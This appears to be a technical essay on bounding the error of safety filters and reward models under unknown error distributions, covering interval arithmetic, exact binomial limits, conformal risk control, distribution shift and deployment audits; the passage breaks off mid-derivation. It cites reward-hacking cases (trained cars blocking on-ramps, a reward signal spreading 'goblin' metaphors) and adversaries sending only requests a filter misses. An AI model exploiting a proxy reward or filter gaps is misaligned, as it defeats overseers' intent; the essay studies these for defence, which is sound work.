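# Bounding the effects of reward-model and classifier error when the error distribution is unknown

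## What is being bounded, and what is not known about the error

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as harmful and harmless messages. A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to behaviour, most often an AI system's answer to a prompt, as a substitute for a person's judgement. Developers build both from examples that people have labelled or ranked, and both make mistakes on new cases. The mistakes matter because people and other programs act on the output, as when a chatbot refuses a message, a researcher counts labels, or a training procedure pushes a language model towards answers that score well. The *outcome* is the resulting quantity that people care about, such as the number of harmful messages that get through in a month.

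The people who run such a system can often defend a statement like "the filter misses at most 8% of harmful messages" but have no evidence on whether 3% is more likely than 7%. The 8% figure is an *error limit*, an upper or lower limit on a component's error with no claim about how likely the values within it are. They can use a set of error limits to work out a *bound*, the range of outcomes consistent with those limits.

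For a classifier that detects one property, *prevalence* is the true share of items that have the property. *Sensitivity* is the share of items with the property that the classifier flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it does not flag. *Specificity* is the share of items without the property that the classifier does not flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share it wrongly flags. Each pair sums to 1. Developers estimate these rates by counting errors on a *validation sample*, a set of items with trusted labels. A reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, and the value it should represent is the *true reward*. The gap between them can be of any size in either direction.

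When a safety filter misses a harmful request, the request reaches the system behind the filter and does damage directly. Labelling errors can also do damage indirectly, by producing wrong statistics. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on those labels and compared each conclusion with the one that the correct labels supported. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models of the time, and about half were wrong with small models. A model's labelling performance contributed only 8% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and the strongest predictor was how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance. A classifier's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how wrong the outcome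 will be.

Errors in a reward can leave a trained system worse than its scores suggest. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI used a reward signal that accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

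### The running example: a safety filter

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 requests a month, of which between 0.1% and 0.5% are harmful, and it misses between 2% and 8% of the harmful ones. These figures are invented, but it is common to multiply a total by a prevalence and an error rate.

misses = 1,000,000 × prevalence × miss rate

Both rates are positive, so the product is smallest when both are smallest and largest when both are largest. The low end is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20 misses, and the high end is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.08 = 400. False alarms do not affect this count, though they would if the outcome were the number of legitimate users turned away.

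The bound of 20 to 400 is *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow it without further information or assumptions. For example, the limits allow a month with 5,000 harmful requests and an 8% miss rate, which gives exactly 400 misses. A *vacuous* bound excludes nothing, such as a bound of 0 to 1 on a rate. The *requirement* is the worst outcome that the people responsible will accept. In this example it is 250 misses a month, so 400 would be too many.

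### Variation between cases, and ignorance of a fixed quantity

"The miss rate is uncertain" can mean that the rate varies. A filter may catch almost all harmful requests in English but a much smaller share of them in a language that was rare in its training data. The spread of miss rates across languages is a property of the filter and its traffic, and someone could measure it with enough labelled requests. The sentence can also mean that the miss rate is a single unknown number. For example, the share of harmful requests that the filter missed last month is fixed, so a probability distribution for it would describe someone's beliefs.

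Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, describe the usual distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which is inherent variability that persists even under complete information, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that better data can reduce. The distinction affects the choice of mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty* (2007) uses a probability distribution for a quantity that takes random values, and an interval for one with a single, imprecisely known value. Much practice ignores this distinction, and *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) points to the often unspoken assumption that random variation can model lack of knowledge. Some analysts keep the two apart by putting a second layer of distributions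 over the unknown parameters of the first. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, object that this often requires assumptions nobody can justify.

The filter involves both. In the running example, the limits of 2% and 8% apply to the share of harmful requests that the filter actually misses that month, so the range of 20 to 400 misses covers the actual count. If the limits applied to a long-run miss rate instead, chance could push the count somewhat outside that range. With 5,000 harmful requests, each missed independently with probability 8%, the count has a standard deviation of about 19, so 420 misses in a month would not be unusual.

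### Grades of knowledge about an error

Partial knowledge can be useful, and there are several levels of it between knowing nothing and knowing everything. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya work through these levels in *Whereof one cannot speak*, for risk analysts who have little data.

With **a range only**, the analyst knows just a minimum and a maximum. The cumulative distribution (the share of cases at or below each value) must rise from 0 to 1 between them, but it can do so in any way. The uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly, is one of infinitely many candidates, and Ferson and colleagues describe it as one "for which there is neither evidence nor argument".

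**A range and a mean** together rule out many more distributions than a range alone. If the filter's monthly miss rate always lies between 2% and 8% and averages 3%, it cannot have been 8% every month. The cumulative distributions that remain lie between two curves, which form a probability box. A reliable median narrows the box by fixing one point that the cumulative distribution must pass through. Knowing where the distribution peaks also narrows the box, provided it has only one peak.

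**Error rates with limits** are what analysts usually have for classifiers. They know the shape of the error distribution but have only an interval for its parameters. A filter either catches a harmful request or misses it, so the miss rate fully describes the distribution of error on a randomly chosen harmful request, and bounding that rate bounds the whole distribution. A reward model's average error doesn't show how the error is spread across answers. Two reward models can have the same average error while one is slightly wrong everywhere and the other is badly wrong on a few answers, and the difference matters a great deal if training then optimizes for the highest-scoring answers.

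**A full distribution** is the highest grade of knowledge about the error. An analyst can justify claiming it with plenty of data from the population the system will face, or with a well-understood mechanism that determines the distribution's shape.

Each grade of knowledge about the error suits different tools. Aleti, Trubiani and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient Method for Uncertainty Propagation in Robust Software Performance Estimation*, sort the tools by the input description they need: a probability density, a fuzzy membership function (which grades values by how possible they are), the size of the deviation from an estimate, or an interval alone. Problems arise when an analyst knows only enough to give an interval but picks a tool that needs a density.

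### Filling the gap with a convenient distribution

The usual way to do that is to assume that prevalence and miss rate are both uniform between their limits and independent of each other, and then to run a Monte Carlo simulation: draw a random value for each, multiply, repeat many times, and count how often the result is above some level. For more than 300 misses the answer does not even need a simulation. Write *h* for the number of harmful requests and *m* for the miss rate. The possible pairs fill a rectangle with area (5,000 − 1,000) × (0.08 − 0.02) = 240. The pairs with *h* × *m* above 300 fill one corner of it, with area

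∫ (5,000 − 300/*m*) d*m*, from *m* = 0.06 to 0.08, = 100 − 300 ln(4/3) ≈ 13.7

and 13.7/240 is 5.7%. A manager who reads "6% chance of more than 300 misses" will probably take it for a finding about the filter. It rests on no evidence whatever about which values inside the limits are likelier, and other assumptions that look just as innocent move it a long way.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of more than 300 misses |
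|---|---|
| Prevalence and miss rate uniform and independent | 5.7% |
| Both uniform on a logarithmic scale, and independent | 1.9% |
| Number of misses uniform between 20 and 400 | 26% |
| Prevalence and miss rate uniform, with any dependence between them | 0% to 31% |
| The limits alone | 0% to 100% |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a miss rate between 2% and 4% is as likely as one between 4% and 8%. It is no less neutral than the ordinary uniform distribution, because spreading probability evenly requires choosing a scale, and the limits on the miss rate give no reason to choose one scale over another.

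In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking a mailing list of risk analysts a question of the same form: if one number lies between 0.2 and 0.4, another lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known, what is their product? About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, mostly a simulation with independent uniform distributions, which produces a distribution with a hump in the middle. Ferson asked what in the problem justified the hump.

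He also showed that the independence assumption alone can make results misleading. In another of his problems, the analyst knows both input distributions exactly, and a simulation with independent inputs gives a 6.5% chance that the product exceeds 14. If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%.

The uniform calculation can also give a lower risk when the analyst knows less. Suppose the filter's operators lose confidence in their lower limits, so that prevalence may be anywhere from 0% to 0.5% and the miss rate anywhere from 0% to 8%. The worst case is still 400 misses, but the calculated chance of more than 300 falls from 5.7% to 3.4%, because the same corner of high values is now a smaller share of a larger rectangle of possible values.

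Satellite operators have a version of this problem. They decide whether to move a satellite partly on the computed probability of a collision. When they know the orbits poorly, the probability spreads over a large volume of space and little of it falls where the two objects would meet, so the computed figure is low. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, call this a known deficiency that can produce a false sense of safety. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on Bayesian grounds that a low probability is the right one for two satellites about which one knows nothing, since any given pair rarely collides, and that anyone who wants to predict rare events has to collect evidence. That seems correct for satellites, where a long record of non-collisions supports the low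 probability, but no such record supports the filter's 3.4%.

### When assuming a distribution is reasonable

Assuming a distribution is still a reputable practice. JCGM (2008), the international committee that writes guides for measurement laboratories, recommends a uniform distribution when two limits are the only information about a quantity. It relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the available facts, the one with the largest value of −∫ *g* ln *g*, where *g* is the density. That distribution adds the least information beyond the facts. A best estimate with a standard uncertainty leads instead to a normal distribution, and Udwadia, in *Some Results on Maximum Entropy Distributions*, shows how the choice changes when the mean is known as well as the range. NIST, the American standards institute, also recommends the uniform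 distribution when only the limits are known, provided that no information contradicts it. JCGM adds that the analyst should record the reason for the choice, and makes the person who builds the model responsible for it.

Ferson allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for representing a single underlying number, and last month's miss rate is such a number. An operator who needs one figure to plan the review team's workload could reasonably use 150 misses, the average under independent uniform distributions. Ferson objects to uniforms in risk analysis, where people estimate the chance of an extreme result and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

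A laboratory's final figure often combines many small errors from unrelated sources, so assuming the wrong distribution for one of them makes little difference. The filter's operator lacks this protection because the filter has a single miss rate, and if it is 8% this month it may well be 8% next month too. An assumed distribution is easier to justify when a mechanism determines its shape, as with rounding to the nearest digit or random sampling, or when every plausible alternative leads to the same decision. The operator can check the second condition by trying a few alternatives, as in the table above. The condition fails for the 300-miss question, where the decision depends on which distribution is assumed.

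### What someone who states a bound is claiming

An operator who reports "20 to 400 misses" is claiming that the count falls in that range if prevalence and miss rate are within their limits. The range does not imply that the midpoint, 210, is the best guess, that 390 is unlikely, or that all the values are equally likely. It is consistent with a filter that misses 400 harmful requests every month.

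The bound is guaranteed only if its condition holds. Ferson and colleagues state the guarantee for their own bounds in the same form, saying that the result encloses the truth if the model is correct and the input bounds enclose the true inputs. If 0.7% of requests turn out to be harmful, an 8% miss rate gives 560 misses per million requests, and nothing in the calculation would have shown the operator that an input bound was wrong. The calculation also would not reveal requests that reach the AI system by a route the filter does not cover.

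Sometimes the condition cannot be met. Kutej and Rass use "ignorance" only for situations in which an analyst cannot meaningfully specify even a plausible range because the relevant mechanisms or outcomes are unknown. A filter's operator is arguably in that position when the filter faces a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. The operator could then defend only 0% and 100% as limits on the miss rate, and the bound would run from 0 to 5,000.

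## Establishing limits on the error, and checking that they still hold in use

The limits of 2% and 8% on the filter's miss rate could have come from a validation sample. Suppose the operator randomly samples 230 harmful requests from past traffic, runs the filter on them and counts 10 misses. The observed miss rate is 4.3%, but a filter with a somewhat higher or lower true miss rate could easily have produced the same count. The operator therefore needs a way to calculate limits on the true rate from the count.

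### Exact limits from a count of errors

The Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) interval does this. Its upper limit is 7.9%, the miss rate at which the probability of 10 or fewer misses in 230 requests is 2.5%. Its lower limit is 2.1%, the rate at which the probability of 10 or more misses is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of samples give an interval that contains it. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for *s* errors in *n* trials. The limits are the α/2 quantile of a Beta(*s*, *n* − *s* + 1) distribution and the 1 − α/2 quantile of a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s*) distribution, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. These limits apply to the long-run miss rate, not to the share missed in any one month.

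If the filter misses nothing in the sample, the upper limit has a simple form. A filter with miss rate *p* catches *n* independent harmful requests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% with *n* = 300 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

so zero misses in 300 harmful examples supports a 95% upper limit of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. This limit puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, which suits an operator who cares only about the worst case.

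The calculation doesn't depend on how the filter works, but it requires test cases drawn independently from the population that matters. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), which audits the confidence scores of language models, includes a group of 510 answers to only 179 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so these carry less information than 510 independent answers would. An operator who tests a filter on 300 rewordings of ten attacks may have closer to ten independent trials, and zero misses in ten trials gives an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate.

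Some analysts add assumptions because testing a black box can take more cases than they have. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) assumes that a classifier's scores are normally distributed and estimates the error rate from limits on their mean and standard deviation. In a simulation with 200 test cases per class, the classifier got 3% of one class wrong and the method gave an upper bound of 7.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 6 errors in 200 cases has an upper limit of 6.4% and requires no assumption about the scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 7.3% includes an allowance for the chance that the method's own confidence limits fail. But the normality assumption may not hold in real data. In the paper's breast cancer data, the scores of the benign cases failed a normality test.

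### Several limits, separate samples and wrong labels

Most bounds depend on more than one limit, and any of them may be wrong. If the operator has a 95% interval for prevalence and another for the miss rate, the chance that both hold may be as low as 90%. Park and colleagues keep the total chance of failure at δ by giving each of *K* limits a chance of δ/*K*, which works however the failures are related. Suppose the operator tests ten categories of harm, with 300 examples of each, and the filter misses none. Each category's limit now has a 0.5% chance of failure instead of 5%, and the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 1.0% to 1.75%. This modest increase is worth accepting to have a limit on every category, because an average can look good even when one group is very bad. For example, in the group of 510 answers above, the language model's average confidence was 0.92, but about 1% of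 the answers were correct.

Developers also get limits that are too low if they choose a filter and measure it on the same examples. A filter that misses 1.5% of harmful requests has a 1% chance of catching all 300 in a test sample. If a developer tries 20 such filters whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches all 300 is 19%, and the developer will probably pick that one and report a limit of 1%. Choosing the filter on one sample and calculating the limit on another, unused sample avoids this problem. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* follows this rule in its confidence audit, which tested 300 plans for correcting confidence scores. Seven plans triggered a correction, and all seven lowered the measured error on fresh prompts, but none passed the audit's conservative test for a guaranteed improvement.

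The labels in the validation sample may also be wrong. If a labeller marks a harmless request as harmful and the filter rightly passes it, the operator wrongly counts a miss. Suppose 2% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. The lower limit on the miss rate then falls from 2.1% to (2.1 − 2)/98, or about 0.1%, because wrong labels could account for nearly all the misses.

The opposite mistake, overlooking a harmful request, is more dangerous. Such requests never enter the sample of harmful examples, and the filter may well miss them too, since subtle requests are hard for both labellers and the filter to detect. If labellers overlook a share *u* of harmful requests and the filter misses at most a share *m* of the rest, the true miss rate could be as high as *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*. With *u* = 2% and *m* = 1%, this limit is about 3%, mostly because of the requests labellers overlook.

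The operator therefore also needs a limit on the labellers' errors, which could come from having experts relabel a random sample of the traffic. If language models do the labelling, people can check some of the labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a procedure that uses earlier checks to choose which items people check next, within a target rate of checking.

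### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

An operator can also start from a target miss rate and look for a threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to do this without assuming any shape for the error distribution. Their method works with a loss, a number for how bad each result is. For the filter, the loss is 1 when it misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches one. The operator runs the filter on *n* harmful examples and picks the least cautious threshold for which

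(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 300 examples and a target of 1%, this allows two misses. The chance that the filter misses the next harmful request is then at most 1%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. If the 300 examples and the next harmful request are exchangeable, the next request is equally likely to be any of the 301. A threshold that misses at most 1% of all 301 therefore has at most a 1% chance of missing the next one. The operator can't test a request that hasn't arrived, so the "+ 1" in the formula counts it as a miss, which can only make the threshold more cautious.

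The guarantee is an average over possible samples of examples, so the error rate for a particular sample can exceed the target. If the filter's scores have no ties and the threshold allows two misses in 300, the filter's true miss rate will be above 1% for 42% of samples and above 2% for 6% of them. A Clopper–Pearson limit of 1% would have required zero misses. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) likewise warns that an error rate above the target on one test set doesn't contradict its guarantee. The average itself is accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed in medical images, and over 1,000 random splits of the data the mean was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

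The loss must also never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition, but the sum of misses and false alarms does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the actual loss can be almost anything when the condition fails. The most cautious setting must meet the target too, which a filter can always do by blocking everything.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) extends the method by using the part of the permitted loss that the original procedure leaves unused. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to limit how far a new policy (a system's rule for choosing actions) may depart from a safe one. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average of the worst losses rather than of all losses, but still needs exchangeable cases. Exchangeability is usually the hardest condition to defend, because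 it fails as soon as next month's harmful requests differ from last month's.

### Four kinds of limit on a reward model's error

Developers measure a reward model's errors on answers from a *reference policy*, typically the language model before it is trained on the reward. They can set a limit on the largest error, the mean-square error, the correlation between proxy and true reward, or how the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A later section explains what each limit guarantees about a newly trained policy.

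A limit on the largest error must hold for every possible answer. Developers can establish one by checking every answer, which is feasible for a program that chooses among a few hundred actions but not for one that writes text. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, but that limit rules nothing out. Sampling cannot establish such a limit. If 30,000 sampled answers contain no error above some size, the 95% upper limit on the share of answers with larger errors is 0.01%, but the sample does not limit how large those errors are. Training on the proxy reward may then make those answers common. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects this kind of limit for realistic cases because a proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

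The mean-square error is the average squared difference between the two rewards under the reference policy. Developers can estimate it from a random sample of answers with trusted scores, but a confidence limit requires a cap on the error. Without a cap, an error of 100 on one answer in 10,000 could add 1 to the mean-square error, and a sample of 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of missing every such answer. If no error can exceed 1, an observed mean-square error of 0.04 in 1,000 answers gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.08 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of capped quantities.

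The correlation *r* between proxy and true reward comes from the same kind of sample. It does not depend on the units of the two rewards, which is useful because a reward model's scale is often arbitrary. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the mean-square error is 2(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4. A measured correlation is evidence only about the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found positive correlations in five test environments, including a traffic simulator where average speed was the proxy for short commutes. The two were correlated among ordinary drivers, but when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, and the drivers stuck behind them waited indefinitely.

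It also depends on how closely the stand-in matches the true reward. In their language-model environment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, describes the correlation as an assumption and the true reward as hidden.

The tail of an error distribution covers the rarest and largest errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of a value above *x* falls at least exponentially fast as *x* grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so extreme values are much more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the larger one also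 scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

This is weak evidence about the error. The experiment measured the tail of the reward, and Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong indication, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed too. They also say that sampling is an inefficient way to probe an extreme tail, so they searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one raised the reward only modestly and was so improbable that the chat model would essentially never write it. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out worse strings that the search missed.

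Reward models that learn from comparisons can also have errors that no amount of comparison data would reveal. Developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to that prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether the 5 belongs there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem in general and note that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

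Suppose the true rewards of a good and a bad answer are 1 and 0 on each of two prompts, and the proxy rewards are 6 and 5 on one prompt and −4 and −5 on the other. The proxy ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but it adds a constant of 5 on the first prompt and −5 on the second, so every error has size 5 and the correlation over all four answers is only 0.10. These constants are harmless for a policy that chooses answers but not prompts. Developers should therefore subtract from each reward, true and proxy, its average for that prompt under the reference policy before they measure the error. If a program compares scores between prompts, for instance to block every answer that scores below zero, the constants matter and developers need ratings on an absolute scale.

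### Carrying a limit to a changed population

The operator's 1% limit applies to the harmful requests that the sample came from. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it, but a change in the kinds of harmful request does. Two simple allowances cover such changes.

The *total variation* between two populations of cases is the largest difference, over all sets of cases, in the share of the population that a set makes up. The requests that the filter misses are one such set, so if the total variation is at most δ, their share can rise by at most δ. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves the same for the average of any loss between 0 and 1. The other allowance applies if no case has become more than Γ times as common. The missed requests as a group are then at most Γ times as common, so the operator multiplies the limit by Γ.

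With δ = 5% the 1% limit becomes 6%, and with Γ = 3 it becomes 3%. If there are 5,000 harmful requests in a month and the requirement is at most 250 misses, only the 3% limit is low enough, since it corresponds to 150 misses and the 6% limit to 300.

| Change among the harmful requests | Limit on miss rate | Most misses expected in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 50 |
| Total variation of at most 5% | 6% | 300 |
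| No case more than 3 times as common | 3% | 150 |
| 2% entirely new, and the rest at most 3 times as common | 4.9% | 247 |

Adding δ allows for new kinds of request and assumes that the filter misses all of them. Multiplying by Γ can't account for new kinds, because three times a frequency of zero is still zero. The last row combines the two adjustments to give 2% + 98% × 3% = 4.9%.

The operator still has to justify δ or Γ, and real differences can be large. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the harm categories in its training prompts with those in public safety tests. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts, so Γ would have to be at least 5.6. Three other categories together made up 64.1% of the training prompts and 46.5% of the test prompts, so δ would have to be at least 17.6%. Both values may need to be higher,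 since requests can also change within a category.

Setting a limit for each category reduces the allowance needed for a changed mix. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the performance of safety filters varies substantially between risk categories, so a change in the mix can change the miss rate even if the filter stays the same. With the ten simultaneous limits of 1.75%, the overall limit stays at 1.75% however the mix of those categories changes. Only changes within a category, or new categories, need a further allowance. Setting the ten limits requires 3,000 harmful examples instead of 300.

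Conformal risk control needs the same allowances. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that sums the total variation over every example in the sample, so a 5% shift with 300 examples adds 1,500 percentage points and makes the bound vacuous. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* adds it only once, because the threshold is already fixed when the new cases arrive. If the operator knows how much more common each kind of case has become, reweighting the examples is better still. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger samples and that estimating the weights introduces another error. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates a different allowance by multiplying the distance the inputs have moved by a limit on how sharply the loss can change with the input.

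For a reward model's mean-square error, multiplying by Γ works, but adding an allowance for δ works only if the squared error has a cap, in which case the allowance is δ times the cap. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs an example in which moving about two cases in *N* far out into the tail makes the loss that one case in *N* exceeds far larger, while the population stays almost identical to the original by two common measures of distance.

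### When someone chooses the inputs

Both allowances give correct but vacuous bounds against an adversary who finds requests that the filter misses and sends only those. If the filter misses 1% of ordinary harmful requests, the adversary can make that 1% all of the harmful traffic. Those requests are then 100 times as common, so multiplying gives 1% × 100 = 100%. The total variation is 99%, so adding gives 1% + 99% = 100%. A larger validation sample doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary needs only one request that works and can repeat it.

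Park and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs from their guarantee for this reason, along with changed populations in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for an adversary who can make only a stated set of changes to an input. They count an example as missed if any permitted change would make the filter miss it. This works if someone can list and test all the changes, which is realistic for small changes to an image's pixels but much less so for rewording a request. The operator might instead argue that adaptive attackers send at most 1% of harmful requests, and assume that the filter misses all of those. The operator would need evidence about the attackers to support that limit, and a validation sample doesn't provide it.

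### Checks after deployment

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data resembling its training data but only 0.448 on the competition's shifted test data. Because validation results can be this misleading, an operator needs to detect such a drop while the filter is in use.

The most direct check is a random audit, in which people label a sample of the requests that the filter let through. It puts an upper limit on the number of misses without assuming anything about prevalence or changes in the traffic. But harmful requests are rare, so the sample has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that at most 250 in a million passed requests are harmful, the operator has to audit about 12,000 and find no harmful ones. Even if the true rate is only 100 in a million, a sample of that size has just a 30% chance of containing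 none. The operator can make the audit more efficient by sampling high-scoring requests more often and weighting the results to correct for it.

This check requires labels. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes two situations with the same input distribution but different error rates, which only labelled cases can distinguish. Monitoring the inputs alone takes less work, and *SafeML* does this by comparing inputs in use with the training inputs and estimating a classifier's accuracy from the distance between them. On one artificial dataset, one of its distance measures gave an estimate of 99% for a simple classifier whose true accuracy averaged 59%. A large change in the inputs is a good reason to audit, but a small change doesn't justify any limit on the error.

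Audits usually continue for months, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who runs a fresh 5% test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the weekly samples are independent. Confidence sequences solve this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value, however often the operator checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) lists confidence sequences among the tools for monitoring deployed language models, along with e-processes, which are running scores of the evidence against a claim.

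An e-process for the filter could test the claim that at most 250 in a million passed requests are harmful, using a score that starts at 1. The operator multiplies the score by 4 for each harmful request that the audit finds and by 0.99925 for each harmless one. If the claim is true, the score doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that it will ever reach 20. Three harmful requests within about the first 1,550 audited would take it past 20, and the operator could reject the claim at once. If the true figure had risen to 1,000 in a million, the score would typically take 5,000 to 6,000 audited requests to reach 20, so the filter could pass many harmful requests before even a well-designed audit detected the change.

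Other signs can appear sooner. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the behaviour of a deployed system can drift when its prompts, model, tools, search system or refusal policy change. An update to any of these is a reason to test the limits again, as is growth in a category of harm by more than the Γ that the operator allowed for. An operator can sometimes tell that a limit is wrong without any labels. If the lower limit on the false-alarm rate is 1% and the filter flags only 0.4% of all traffic, at least one limit must be wrong unless the filter catches almost nothing. A later section applies this type of test to toxicity labels. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, adds that a change in the mix of cases can alter measures of a model's performance. Auditors should therefore compare results within categories before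 they blame the model.

Training a policy with a reward model deliberately shifts the population of answers towards those with high proxy rewards. Developers can pause training at intervals, have people rate a random sample of the new policy's answers, and measure the error again. They can also watch for habits that spread during training without improving the answers, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

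## Carrying intervals through a pipeline, including checks that may fail together

The filter's outcome depends on several error limits at once, and most real systems have more steps than one multiplication. Interval arithmetic handles this by replacing each uncertain number in a calculation with an interval. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, use intervals to find which inputs matter to a neural network's decision, and they give the rules for the four basic operations:

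- [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]
- [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]
- [*a*, *b*] × [*c*, *d*] runs from the smallest to the largest of *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*
- [*a*, *b*] ÷ [*c*, *d*] = [*a*, *b*] × [1/*d*, 1/*c*], provided that [*c*, *d*] does not contain 0

Subtracting intervals pairs opposite ends because a difference is smallest when the first number is low and the second is high. Multiplying them requires all four products of their endpoints because multiplying by a negative number can reverse which product is larger. Suppose an update changes the filter's miss rate by between −1 and +2 percentage points, and 1,000 to 5,000 requests a month are harmful. The four products are −10, −50, 20 and 100, so the update changes monthly misses by between −50 and +100.

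Many formulas consist only of these operations and standard functions such as logarithms. If an analyst replaces every step of such a formula with its interval version, the final interval contains every value the formula can take when its inputs lie within their intervals. This holds because if the intervals going into a step contain the true values, the interval coming out does too. Software keeps rounding errors from breaking the guarantee by rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. The final interval can still be much too wide.

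### When a quantity appears twice

The operator can find the range for the number of harmful requests the filter catches by multiplying the number of harmful requests, 1,000 to 5,000, by the sensitivity, 92% to 98%. This gives the true range, 920 to 4,900. Subtracting the 20 to 400 misses from the number of harmful requests gives 600 to 4,980, which is too wide because the rule for subtraction lets the two numbers vary separately, although the number of misses depends on the number of harmful requests. The low end of 600, for example, combines 1,000 harmful requests with 400 misses, a miss rate of 40%, while a sensitivity of at least 92% allows a miss rate of at most 8%.

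The same thing happens in a less obvious way with the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful, which matters to a team that reviews them. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The usual formula is

share = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If prevalence is 0.1% to 0.5%, sensitivity is 92% to 98% and the false-alarm rate is 1% to 3%, the numerator is 0.00092 to 0.0049 and the denominator is 0.01087 to 0.03487. Dividing these intervals gives a share of 0.026 to 0.451. The upper end is impossible because prevalence would have to be 0.5% in the numerator and the second term of the denominator, but 0.1% in the denominator's first term.

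Dividing the top and bottom by *ps* gives an equivalent formula:

share = 1 / (1 + (1/*p* − 1) × *f*/*s*)

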